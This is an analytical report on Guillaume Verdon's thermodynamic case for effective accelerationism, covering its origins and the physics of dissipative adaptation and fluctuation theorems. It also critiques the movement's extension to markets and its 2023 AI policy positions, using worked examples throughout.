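# Guillaume Verdon's thermodynamic argument for effective accelerationism, 2022–2024

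## Who made the argument, and the terms it uses

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants to speed up technological and economic growth, above all the development of artificial intelligence. Its founders launched it on Twitter in 2022 and chose the name partly as a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good and has focused much of its effort on the dangers of advanced AI. People who favour faster growth usually appeal to its benefits, such as better medicine or less poverty. Two of e/acc's founders, Guillaume Verdon and the pseudonymous Bayeslord, added an argument from thermodynamics, the branch of physics that deals with heat and work. They argued that physical law makes matter more likely to exist if it captures and uses up more energy, that life, intelligence and markets all result from this tendency, and that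 people ought to help it along.

### The authors and their texts

Verdon, a French Canadian from Montreal, trained as a theoretical physicist. In a December 2023 interview (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he says he set out to find a theory of everything and worked on black holes and the early universe, but then lost faith in that project. He moved to quantum computing, which uses the quantum states of matter to calculate, and to quantum machine learning, which trains AI models on quantum computers. At the University of Waterloo, he helped start TensorFlow Quantum, a software library that joins quantum programs to neural networks. He then worked at X, Alphabet's secretive research lab, formerly called Google X. The investor Joe Lonsdale introduces him as the lab's quantum deep learning lead in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*.

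Verdon told Fridman that after about eight years in the field, he realised he had studied the very small and the very large but skipped the scale in between. That scale includes proteins, gases and living bodies, and he came to think that thermodynamics is the theory that matters most there. This led to a company, Extropic, and an anonymous Twitter account, Beff Jezos. Extropic is trying to build chips that carry out machine learning as a physical process, drawing on the thermodynamics of systems out of equilibrium. On the Twitter account, he tried applying the same physics to societies and economies. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) noted with approval that Extropic had raised $14.1 million. Verdon therefore had a commercial stake in faster AI development while he was arguing for it.

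Much less is public about Bayeslord. Verdon told Fridman that Bayeslord is a different person, co-founded e/acc and wrote its manifesto with him, and was "still anonymous, luckily and hopefully forever". The podcast Upstream also billed Bayeslord as a founder. Nadia Asparouhova's New Atlantis essay *Tech Strikes Back* quotes Bayeslord insisting that e/acc has nothing against people working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what humans want. Bayeslord called this work "reliability engineering" and thought it valuable, although critics often assume e/acc opposes it.

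Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in a tweet in May 2022, and in the same month four pseudonymous authors, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a first newsletter. The fullest written version of the thermodynamic argument is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), a few pages of bullet points published on 10 July 2022. It credits "the original post by Swarthy", another pseudonymous writer. The authorship of another Substack post, "What the F* is e/acc?", is less certain. It is attributed to Verdon because Fridman read from it to him with the words "you write" and Verdon did not correct him. The passage lists four goals: harnessing more energy, growing the population and the economy, building artificial general intelligence, and travelling to other planets and stars.

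During 2023 the two founders argued their case in podcasts and live audio discussions on Twitter, still under their pseudonyms. In one discussion that March, the musician Grimes told them they were frightening people and would bring on the regulation they opposed. Mollman (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* that the well-known investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had nevertheless added "e/acc" to their profiles.

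In early December 2023, Forbes revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos. Its reporters had compared recordings of his physics talks with the voice in the Twitter discussions, and Verdon says they also went through company filings and his private Facebook account. The Fridman interview followed on 29 December. Later interviews included Lonsdale's and a long one on the crypto podcast Bankless, which has chapters titled "Thermodynamics & Life" and "Cancer Also Grows?". In 2025 Verdon was still working at Extropic, on a chip whose bits take their values partly by chance. It is unclear whether he would still make the argument for e/acc as he did in 2022 and 2023.

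### How seriously they meant it

The tone makes it hard to tell how much of this the authors believed. According to Asparouhova, Verdon has admitted that the May 2022 announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately absurd or careless post. The July post appeared in Beff's Newsletter, which the newsletter directory Reletter lists under the tagline "Schizoid thoughts about effective accelerationism", and it opens with a warning that what follows is "quickly put together point-form notes". Verdon also told Fridman that Beff began as a character, made by pushing his own thoughts "to a bit more extreme". He told Forbes, as Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising*, that he is "just a gentle Canadian" and that the algorithms amplify the account's intensity.

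When Fridman asked whether e/acc was a cult, Verdon answered that it was fun and brought up meta-irony, a style of joking that leaves the audience unsure whether the speaker is serious. He gave the example "we talk about thermodynamics being our god". Later in the interview, he described the writing on e/acc's principles and tenets as "kind of my experimentation" with using thermodynamics to understand the world.

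Elsewhere in the interview, however, Verdon said that the jokes were deliberate camouflage for what he called deep truths, because he thought it was very hard to argue with a cartoon frog. He compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it. When Fridman asked for the "why" of the whole machine, Verdon answered that it was thermodynamics. He also thought that the pessimism of late 2021 and early 2022 was a hyperstition, an idea that helps to make itself true by being believed, and he wanted to spread an optimism that would work the same way.

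Verdon meant the physical claim seriously, though the god talk was partly a joke and the persona was partly an act. He repeated the claim under his own name, to a large audience, in much the same words as in 2022. It is fair to examine it as an argument, with some allowance for the loose wording of a hurried list.

### Entropy, free energy, dissipation and equilibrium

A mug of coffee at 77°C in a kitchen at 20°C cools, and the kitchen warms very slightly, until both reach the same temperature and nothing further changes. This end state is called equilibrium. Nobody has seen a lukewarm mug draw heat from the air and become hot again, although the total energy would be the same. The heat spreads out because random jostling moves molecules between ways of sharing the energy, and there are vastly more of these when the energy is spread through the kitchen than when much of it is in the mug.

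Entropy measures how many arrangements there are. In Boltzmann's formula,

S = k ln W,

W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what we observe of a system, k is a constant and S is the entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, tends to rise until the system reaches equilibrium.

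When heat Q leaves something at absolute temperature T, its entropy falls by Q/T. When the heat arrives somewhere else, the entropy there rises by Q divided by the temperature of that place. The coffee starts at 350 kelvin and the kitchen is at 293. If 1,000 joules flow from the coffee to the kitchen, enough to cool an ordinary mug by about one degree, the coffee's entropy falls by 1,000/350, or 2.857 joules per kelvin, and the kitchen's rises by 1,000/293, or 3.413. Total entropy rises by 0.556 joules per kelvin.

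A tiny engine running between the mug and the kitchen could have turned at most a fraction 1 − 293/350 of that heat into useful work, or about 163 of the 1,000 joules. The part that can still do work is called free energy. If the coffee just stands there, no work gets done and the 163 joules warm the air slightly. This loss, called dissipation, equals the temperature of the kitchen multiplied by the entropy produced (293 × 0.556 ≈ 163). Using up free energy and producing entropy are therefore two descriptions of the same event, which is why Verdon and Bayeslord can write of converting free energy "to more entropy".

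The entropy of the coffee fell as it cooled, but this did not violate the second law, because the entropy of the kitchen rose by more. The same is true of living things. A growing animal builds molecules into highly improbable structures, and its entropy is far lower than that of the same atoms scattered about. But it also takes in free energy as food and gives off heat and waste, raising the entropy of its surroundings by more than its own entropy falls. It stays out of equilibrium only while it has a supply of free energy, much as coffee on a warming plate stays hot only while the plate is plugged in. Verdon describes life as "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy".

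All of that is textbook physics, and it explains why the second law permits life. Verdon and Bayeslord go further, claiming that physics makes life likely, as well as forms of life that consume ever more energy.

### The argument in six steps

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* mixes physics, economics and advice in its bullet points, and the interview moves between topics. This report arranges the argument into six steps. Steps 1 to 4 are claims of fact, step 5 is a value judgement, and step 6 is the advice that Verdon and Bayeslord draw from the first five.

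1. **Physics favours matter that captures and dissipates more free energy.** Verdon and Bayeslord hold that futures in which matter has adapted itself to do this are exponentially more probable than others. They take the idea from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, that matter driven by an outside energy source can drift into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well.

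2. **Life, evolution and intelligence are cases of this.** More copies of an organism use up free energy faster, so on this account the tendency in step 1 explains why living things replicate, and evolution is a special case of it. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale: it lets an organism find patterns in its environment that lead to more resources. Consciousness, they suggest, appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

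3. **So are firms and markets.** Verdon and Bayeslord use the word meta-organism for a group of agents that acts as a whole, such as a company or a state. Meta-organisms compete, and under capitalism resources typically flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation, which leads them to describe capitalism as a form of intelligence. By 2023 Verdon was speaking of a techno-capital machine, in which humans, technology, capital and memes (ideas that spread from person to person) all put selective pressure on one another.

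4. **Such systems adapt best when variance is high and central control is low.** Variance here means the diversity of firms, ideas, technologies and rules on which selection can act. Planners and regulators, the two argue, work from models far too simple for a chaotic society and from information that degrades on its way up the hierarchy. They also tend to suppress variance, because a more uniform society is easier to control.

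5. **The process is good.** In 2022 Verdon and Bayeslord expressed this as following the "will of the universe". Verdon was plainer with Fridman: the adaptation that produced us "is good and we should keep it going". He called this the core thesis of e/acc and treated everything else as a question of how to keep the system adaptable.

6. **So people should accelerate it, AI included.** In practice this means leaving AI research free, letting markets find the uses of new technologies, and opposing regulation that would slow them down. It also means climbing the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by the power they use. The limit towards which Verdon and Bayeslord want to hurry is the technocapital singularity, and they do not require that the minds that reach it be human. To spread to the stars, they write, intelligence will have to move to "non-biological substrates".

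## The physical claim: does nature favour what uses up the most energy?

The first two steps of the argument rest on the claim in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Verdon made nearly the same claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that an arrangement of matter is "exponentially" likelier the more free energy it can gain and the more heat it gives off. The word "exponentially" comes from a real equation containing the exponential of the entropy produced. But that equation compares a process with its own reversal, while Verdon is comparing different futures.

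### Three results under one name

Verdon and Bayeslord derive their claim from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". This name runs together three separate results.

The oldest is the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. A grain of dust in water jitters because molecules keep hitting it, and the same collisions slow it down when something pulls it along. The theorem links the two effects, so a physicist can work out the drag from the jitter. *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) notes that the theorem holds only to first order in the perturbation. In practice, this limits it to gentle disturbances close to equilibrium, and living things are far from equilibrium.

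Christopher Jarzynski's equality of 1997 has no such restriction. Suppose an experimenter pulls a folded molecule open thousands of times and records the work W each time. The average work is more than the free energy difference ΔF between the folded and open states, because pulling wastes some energy as heat. Jarzynski proved that the average of exp(−W/kT) nevertheless equals exp(−ΔF/kT), however fast the experimenter pulls. (T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.) Experimenters can therefore use irreversible pulls to calculate ΔF, an equilibrium quantity, as *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) explains.

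Gavin Crooks published the third result in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy*. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) describes it as a detailed version of Jarzynski's relation, which is an average over all the repetitions. In its simplest form, the Crooks relation is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy that the forward process produces. In the example of the cooling coffee, the flow of 1,000 joules raised total entropy by 0.556 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k, which is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, gives about 4 × 10²². The heat is therefore e to the power of 4 × 10²² times likelier to flow out of the mug than back into it.

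We can't use this to predict which of two different things will happen next. Burning a sheet of paper produces a lot of entropy, so paper is far more likely to turn into smoke and ash than smoke and ash are to turn back into paper. But paper can sit in a library for centuries without burning, because a flame has to ignite it first.

Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a particle that hops between two states with energies E₁ and E₂, separated by a barrier of height B. It hops from state 1 to state 2 at a rate proportional to exp(−(B − E₁)/kT), and back at a rate proportional to exp(−(B − E₂)/kT). The ratio of the first rate to the second is exp((E₁ − E₂)/kT), the exponential of the heat released divided by kT, as the Crooks relation requires. B cancels, so a higher barrier slows the hops in both directions without changing the ratio.

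### Comparing two futures

To compare two futures, one can apply the Crooks relation twice, to a system that starts in state A and might end up in B or in C, and divide the results. In the simplest case,

P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × exp[(S_B − S_C)/k],

where S_B and S_C are the amounts of entropy produced on the way to each outcome. Verdon's claim uses only the exponential. The bracket in front of it, which compares how easily the two outcomes reverse, can easily outweigh it.

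Suppose outcome B dissipates 10 kT and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of running backwards to A in the same length of time. Outcome C dissipates only 5 kT, and its reversal has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then:

- P(A→B) = 10⁻⁸ × e¹⁰ ≈ 0.0002
- P(A→C) = 10⁻⁴ × e⁵ ≈ 0.015

C dissipates half as much as B but is about 67 times more likely. B's extra dissipation multiplies its relative chances by 148, but its lower reversal probability divides them by 10,000. If both outcomes were equally easy to reverse, B would be 148 times more likely than C, as Verdon's claim implies.

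The full equation of Perunov and colleagues accounts for the vast number of atomic arrangements that an outcome such as "a living cell" covers, and for variation in dissipation from one run to the next. Of its four terms, one favours outcomes that are closer to thermal equilibrium. Another favours outcomes that reverse easily, because a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions, so the states a system can quickly reach tend to be states it can quickly leave. A third favours outcomes that the system reaches by dissipating more on average. This term includes the effect of the end state's energy, because a fall to lower free energy counts as dissipation.

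The remaining term counts against outcomes whose dissipation varies. If the amount dissipated follows a bell curve, the penalty is half the variance, with energy measured in units of kT. An average of 10 kT with a standard deviation of 4 kT therefore counts the same as a steady 2 kT.

England and his co-authors called the idea that driven systems move in whatever direction releases more heat "too simple to be true in general". In a 2014 draft, Perunov and colleagues had already warned that paths which maximise average dissipation alone need not lead to likely outcomes.

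They also point out that in a steady state the average and the spread cancel exactly. A system that burns fuel all day and ends up as it began gains nothing in the equation from the fuel it burned. The equation counts the dissipation on the way to an outcome, which may be a poor guide to what the system does afterwards. The paper's example is a wine glass that vibrates in tune with a song until it shatters. The glass had to absorb a lot of energy to shatter, but the shards absorb hardly any. Verdon's argument requires future matter to be good at capturing energy, but the equation only supports a claim about the energy dissipated while that matter was taking shape.

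### The evidence for dissipative adaptation

England's hypothesis is more modest than Verdon's claim and has some support, including a calculation in the 2016 paper. A particle sits in the middle of three states in a row, while an outside force raises and lowers the energy of the left state and of the barrier between it and the middle. If the barriers start at 10 kT, the particle is 148 times as likely to hop left as right at the moment in the cycle most favourable to a left hop, and about 27 times as likely on average. The left hop typically dissipates 5 kT, and the right hop dissipates nothing. The more likely hop does dissipate more energy here, but the drive was designed so that both hops were equally easy to reverse.

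England had applied similar reasoning to a living thing in 2013, in *Statistical physics of self-replication*. Because nobody has seen two bacteria merge back into one by running cell division in reverse, he set an upper limit on the probability of it, using the rate at which the bonds in proteins break spontaneously in water. From this he calculated that a dividing *E. coli* must release at least roughly 7 × 10¹⁰ kT of heat. He estimated that the real bacterium, which divides about every 20 minutes, releases less than six times that minimum. The result is a lower bound on the heat released by copying, and it gives no reason to expect organisms to exceed it. If anything, the bacterium's closeness to the minimum suggests that selection favoured using less energy.

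Two simulation studies followed in 2017. Jordan Horowitz and England built random networks of 25 reacting chemicals, where only rare combinations of concentrations could draw on a strong outside source of energy. Over long periods, the networks tended towards states finely tuned to extremes of that outside forcing. *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* simulated particles that jostled, reacted and bonded while a periodic force shook them. Structures emerged that resonated at the frequency of the shaking, and the extra work they absorbed helped stabilise them. Perunov and colleagues also cite an experiment in which silver nanorods, assembling under light of different colours, came to match the frequency of the light.

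These studies show, surprisingly, that matter can adapt to a source of energy without genes or reproduction. But they involve simplified chemistry and metal rods under a regular driving force, and the researchers built the networks so that energy was hard to reach. They do not establish that such adaptation is the usual outcome, let alone that it leads to life.

### From dissipation to replication and intelligence

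Step 2 treats evolution as a special case of the same tendency. This has some basis, since copying is hard to reverse and so must produce entropy. Perunov and colleagues wrote in 2014 that for a system made of self-replicators the Darwinian and thermodynamic accounts "become one and the same". The 2016 paper considers two kinds of replicator, one multiplying twice as fast as the other. Among outcomes with the same probability of reversal, those dominated by the faster kind are the most likely and have produced the most entropy. The paper acknowledges that anyone could have predicted the winner without thermodynamics.

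In the model, the faster kind wins because it leaves more copies, and the copying produces the entropy. Verdon and Bayeslord reverse this and explain replication by the drive to use up free energy. The difference matters whenever an organism can leave more descendants by using less energy. Fish that live in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, which take a lot of energy to maintain, and some bacteria survive harsh conditions as spores with almost no metabolism.

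The same problem appears inside cells. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, tested the idea that living processes work better the more they dissipate, using three models:

- **A molecular motor.** Kinesin is a protein that hauls cargo through the cell, fuelled by a molecule called ATP. Using rates fitted to experimental data, Baiesi and Maes varied the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar. Dissipation rose throughout, but the motor was most efficient at about 3.5.
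- **A daily clock.** In a model chemical oscillator, the rhythm was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation.
- **A sensor.** In a feedback system of the kind that lets a cell adjust to a constant stimulus, the error was also smallest at an intermediate rate.

Baiesi and Maes split the rate of each jump into two factors, one that depends on the entropy produced and one that is the same in both directions. The second factor, like the barrier, cancels out of the Crooks relation, but it still affects how fast everything happens and therefore how well a motor or a clock works. Their examples are models, and they concern performance rather than the odds of life arising, but they are enough to refute any general rule that more dissipation makes for better biology.

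The argument has the least support when applied to intelligence. A brain can help an animal find food, but it uses a lot of energy, and most living things do well without one. None of the four terms refers to intelligence, so whether intelligence is a net benefit depends on the animal and its surroundings. Verdon and Bayeslord also offer their suggestion about consciousness without deriving it from the physics.

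### The tree, the planet and the black hole

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed critique of the physics. It accepts England's derivation but objects to how e/acc uses it. The theory covers a system that can exchange heat with a bath at a fixed temperature while an outside force does work on it. Examples include a dish of bacteria that is kept warm and shaken, and the Earth, which takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space. The theory does not cover the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy.

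Even where the theory applies, it may not favour life. The post imagines a tree and its soil behind a barrier that only radiation can cross. The leaves turn some of the sunlight into sugar, the tree burns the sugar, and eventually all the absorbed energy becomes heat. Without the tree, the sunlight would warm the soil directly. Dissipation therefore gives little reason to expect a tree instead of bare ground, and bare ground is closer to equilibrium. Similarly, Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much nearer the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly the same total amount of solar energy without any life.

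For the universe as a whole, the post uses an inventory of entropy that Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver published in 2010. Supermassive black holes hold about 25 orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars, and the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect us, holds 19 orders of magnitude more than the black holes. *E. coli* would have to double 223 times to match the stars. That would take only three days, but the colony would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Dropping the nutrients into a black hole would produce far more entropy. By the standard formula, one kilogram dropped into a black hole with the mass of the Sun adds about 10⁴⁷ k of entropy, whereas a kilogram of *E. coli* produces less than 10²⁷ k by doubling once.

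The black holes are a good objection to the claim that the universe selects whichever future produces the most entropy, but they matter less to a claim about the Earth, where no black hole is within reach. Verdon and Bayeslord could narrow their claim to say that physics favours life on planets with a steady supply of free energy. The tree is a more serious problem for them because it also counts against this narrower claim.

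### What can be said in reply

One reply is that the tree does make a difference. In 1994, Eric Schneider and James Kay drew on airborne temperature measurements of forests in Oregon. On a sunny day, a clear-cut area was at about 50°C and an old-growth forest at about 25°C. A joule of heat produces about 8 per cent more entropy at the lower temperature. A dark forest also absorbs sunlight that pale ground would reflect. Schneider and Kay concluded that ecosystems develop in ways that degrade incoming energy more thoroughly.

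This fairly corrects the claim that sunlight has the same fate with or without life. But much of the temperature effect disappears if we draw the boundary around the whole planet. The forest stays cool largely by evaporating water, which carries heat into the air, and that heat still escapes to space. The extra absorption remains, although dark rock would absorb sunlight too. So life can raise entropy production, but this doesn't show that raising it is why life exists.

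In *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems*, Moroz and Chong (2026) defend the claim more broadly, arguing that each new level of organisation, from cells to animals to societies with machines, opens up sources of free energy that the previous level could not use. This answers the tree argument better than the forest example does, since sunlight turns into heat by itself but uranium in the ground releases its energy very slowly without reactors. The LessWrong author anticipates this point and replies that people split no uranium on any scale until the 1940s, so fission cannot explain how life began. Fossil fuels only release solar energy that plants stored long ago. Moroz and Chong estimate that the biomass multicellular life produces contains much less than 1 per cent of the energy in sunlight.

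They also assume the point in dispute, that nature dissipates energy as fast as it can. *Minimisation of a Free-Energy-Like Potential for Non-Equilibrium Systems at Steady State* (2009) contrasts a principle of maximum entropy production with the chemist Ilya Prigogine's earlier principle of *minimum* entropy production, which applies close to equilibrium. Baiesi and Maes hold that both principles are generally reliable only close to equilibrium. England and his co-authors took care to distinguish their result from maximum entropy production. Moroz and Chong cite the exponential growth of energy use and economic output as evidence for acceleration, but this does not show that physics made the growth likely.

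When Fridman questioned whether an equation could capture human civilisation, Verdon defended his claim as "just a statistical statement about the future". A lifeless planet or an extinct species does not refute a statistical tendency, just as a lifelong smoker who reaches 95 does not refute the link between smoking and early death. But the worked example above was also statistical, and in it the outcome that dissipated less energy was more likely.

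Verdon also told Fridman that civilisation is far too chaotic for anyone to estimate the probability of particular futures, such as one in which AI kills everyone, and that the laws of physics are therefore the only guide. But the claim that growth is exponentially more likely than stagnation is itself such an estimate. Deriving it from England's equation would require knowing how easily each future could reverse, which nobody can calculate in any detail even for a bacterial colony. The equation does imply that if two futures are equally close to equilibrium, equally easy to reverse and equally reliable in their dissipation, the one that took more dissipation to reach is exponentially more likely. Verdon and Bayeslord have not shown that a growing civilisation and a stagnant one meet those conditions.

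## Markets as part of the same process, and the AI policy drawn from it

Verdon and Bayeslord's advice concerns companies, governments and AI, so their physical claim has to apply to more than living bodies. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they extend it to meta-organisms, such as firms and states, which compete for resources under capitalism. They argue that this competition keeps rearranging civilisation to capture whatever "utility/energy" is within reach, and that capitalism is "hence a form of intelligence".

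On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon described how companies fit into the techno-capital machine, the coupled system of humans, technology, capital and memes. He called a company a "self-sustaining organism" with a function in that system, and preferred companies to nonprofits, which stop working when the money runs out. He also defended billionaires, arguing that people who have invested well earn the right to invest more. On this account, the market learns by moving money towards people and methods that have succeeded before.

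### Physics or analogy?

Verdon defined intelligence for Fridman as the ability to "perceive, predict, and control our world". Markets do something similar. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if none of them knows why. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave this example in 1945 without using thermodynamics.

Verdon and Bayeslord have not derived the claim about capitalism from physics, though the word "hence" implies that they have. England's equation compares outcomes by how much heat is released in reaching them and how easily they reverse, among other things, and nobody has worked out these quantities for a merger or a bankruptcy. The phrase "utility/energy" also conflates utility with energy use, and the two often don't rise together. An LED bulb gives as much light as a 60-watt incandescent bulb for about 9 watts, and customers buy it because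 it dissipates less energy. Verdon could reply that people spend the savings on other things that use energy. They often do, but that is a fact about consumer demand and does not follow from the Crooks relation.

Natural selection is a better basis for extending the argument from organisms to markets. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions don't refer to genes or energy, and firms and products meet them. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which lost its users to better browsers despite Microsoft's monopoly. Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

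But this route leads to a weaker conclusion, because selection favours whatever is good at spreading, which may not be useful to anyone. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which spread quickly and led to the deaths of millions of the Germans it was supposed to benefit. In a market, resources go to firms that please whoever is paying, and a firm can please its customers while its factory poisons a river. Verdon and Bayeslord do write that resources "typically" go to what is useful to civilisation, but they would need economics to show how often that happens.

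### What Verdon took from Nick Land

A footnote in the 2022 post credits the British philosopher Nick Land with having already viewed capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land had also written of a "technocapital singularity" in the 1990s. His later essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as positive feedback, in which commerce and industry excite each other in a runaway process. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to correct any drift from a set temperature. Land calls the capitalist process "inherently nihilistic" because it appeals to nothing outside itself and grows in order to grow. He describes mankind as "its temporary host, not its master".

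Verdon keeps Land's runaway loop, the advice to intensify it, and the idea that the movement is the system becoming aware of itself. Land defines accelerationism as "the self-awareness of capitalism", and Verdon told Fridman that the goal was for the machine "to become self-aware" and engineer its own growth.

Verdon's account is much more optimistic than Land's, although the loop works the same way in both. Land thinks the time available for decisions is collapsing, so that events "increasingly just happen", while Verdon tells people that they have far more power over the future than they think. Verdon finds the machine beautiful, credits it with Amazon's low prices and quick deliveries, and expects people to combine with AI and share in the growth. His optimism depends on an assumption that Land does not make, that selection will keep favouring what is useful to people.

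### Fisher's theorem and a falling average

Verdon and Bayeslord argue that diverse, competitive markets improve faster, citing the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness.

The simplest case is a population of several types that copy themselves, where type i has a share pᵢ of the population and grows at a rate wᵢ, its fitness. Types that grow faster than the average w̄ gain share:

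dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)

The average then changes at the rate

dw̄/dt = Var(w) + the average of dwᵢ/dt.

If each type's fitness stays fixed, the last term is zero and the average rises at a rate equal to the variance. Suppose half of an industry grows at 2 per cent a year and the other half at 10 per cent. The average is 6 per cent and the variance is 0.04², or 0.0016, so average growth initially rises by 0.16 percentage points a year. If every firm grew at 6 per cent, the variance would be zero and selection would not change the average.

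The variance in the theorem is variance in fitness, which is narrower than the diversity of firms, ideas and rules that Verdon wants to protect. A hundred firms that differ in every way except their growth rate have no variance in fitness. The theorem also requires success to be heritable. If a firm grew through luck, its rivals gain nothing by copying it.

The condition that fitness stays fixed causes a more serious problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Imagine a large population in which players meet at random and multiply according to their payoffs:

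| Share who cooperate | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Defectors always do better than cooperators, so selection keeps increasing their share, and the average payoff falls from 2.89 towards 1. At the start, the variance in payoffs is about 0.32, which on its own would raise the average at that rate. But each new defector lowers everyone else's payoff, which contributes about −0.53, so the average falls at a rate of about 0.21.

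Biologists know about this limitation. In 1972, George Price argued that Fisher had meant only the first term, the part of the change due directly to selection. On that reading the theorem holds even in the dilemma, but it no longer implies that average fitness will rise. Verdon's own account of the techno-capital machine makes the difficulty worse. He told Fridman that everything in it "induces selective pressure" on everything else, and in such a system fitness does not stay fixed.

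Part of the original point holds. Selection cannot improve a population whose members are all equally fit, and a farmer who plants several kinds of seed is less likely to lose the whole crop to one disease. But competition can also make everyone worse off, and a rule is often the remedy. With a penalty of 3 for defecting, a defector gets 2 against a cooperator and −2 against another defector. Cooperating then gives the higher payoff in both cases, so selection favours it.

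### The case against central control

Verdon and Bayeslord also argue that planners cannot steer a society well, partly because societies are chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. For example, an error that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. Planners also have poor information and crude models, which often assume that twice the intervention will have twice the effect. Even a state that watched everyone would have to reduce what it saw to a model that people could read, and the two founders think any such model is too simple to steer a society well.

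Their remaining reason is that if a few people control many systems, an enemy only has to corrupt those few. Verdon's example was OpenAI in November 2023, when he said a couple of board members had enough power that they might have brought down the whole organisation.

He compared the solution to quantum error correction. Noise such as stray radiation easily upsets the bits of a quantum computer, so engineers spread each piece of information over many bits to keep damage in one place from destroying it. An ordinary computer can do something similar by storing a bit three times and taking a majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping, the vote is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time.

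The comparison supports having many AI developers only if they fail independently, since three copies that all flip together are no safer than one. Verdon noted that the AI industry depends on Nvidia for chip designs, on TSMC in Taiwan to make them and on ASML for the machines that TSMC uses. Competing firms may also all be tempted to skip safety tests. Besides spreading information out, error correction needs something to detect a fault, predict how it has spread and correct it, as Verdon explained. In an economy, courts, auditors and regulators do some of that work.

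None of these arguments depends on thermodynamics, so the case against central planning would be just as strong if England's hypothesis were false. Hayek made the point about scattered information in 1945. In 1787, more than 60 years before anyone stated the second law, the framers of the US Constitution divided power because they feared its abuse.

The argument from chaos is weaker than the others, because it also undermines Verdon's confidence that free markets will converge on good technologies. Control doesn't always require a forecast, either. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without forecasting the weather, and governments took lead out of petrol without predicting the course of the economy. Chaos is a reason to distrust detailed long-term plans, but not simple rules that people can revise.

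Verdon's alternative is less radical than his rhetoric. He told Fridman that the best systems are hierarchies with local control at each level, like a software company in which programmers revise their code during the day and managers check on them once a week. He said "the real optimum is always somewhere in the middle" between centralisation and decentralisation, and that e/acc was pushing towards decentralisation because others had pushed too far towards centralisation. A regulator that set broad goals and left the methods to firms could fit this model quite well.

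### The AI policy of 2023

Verdon's AI policy begins with liability. He told Fridman that anyone who uses an AI system is, or ought to be, legally responsible for its actions. He argued that businesses liable for their products won't buy unreliable AI, so the market will select for AI that is safe and does what people want.

Fridman read Verdon four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers: independent audits of AI labs, a third of research budgets for safety, compulsory safety measures when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon had already accepted the idea of liability. He called the one-third figure arbitrary and expected auditing firms to "naturally pop up", because customers would want proof that products were reliable. He did not directly address the compulsory measures.

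Verdon most feared a cartel of large AI companies and the government, and he wanted a "separation of AI and state" to prevent it. He thought the leading firms would write any heavy regulation to suit themselves. He wanted open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to stay close behind the best private ones so that no company could dominate the market. He therefore opposed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he believed would put open models under government control and make people register their computing hardware. He argued that the added burden would drive away amateurs who might later make important discoveries, including some about safety.

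Liability is the most promising part of this policy, since it works like the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma. But it needs laws and courts, so the separation of AI and state cannot be complete. It also deters poorly when the possible damage exceeds what the responsible party owns. Suppose a company worth $10 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year. The problem is worse with the student in a basement whom Verdon wants to equip with powerful models.

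Fridman also objected that buyers lack perfect information and that some sellers manipulate them. Verdon replied that this is why people need freedom of speech and information. Free speech helps when someone outside a company discovers a fault, but it doesn't oblige the company to publish its own test results.

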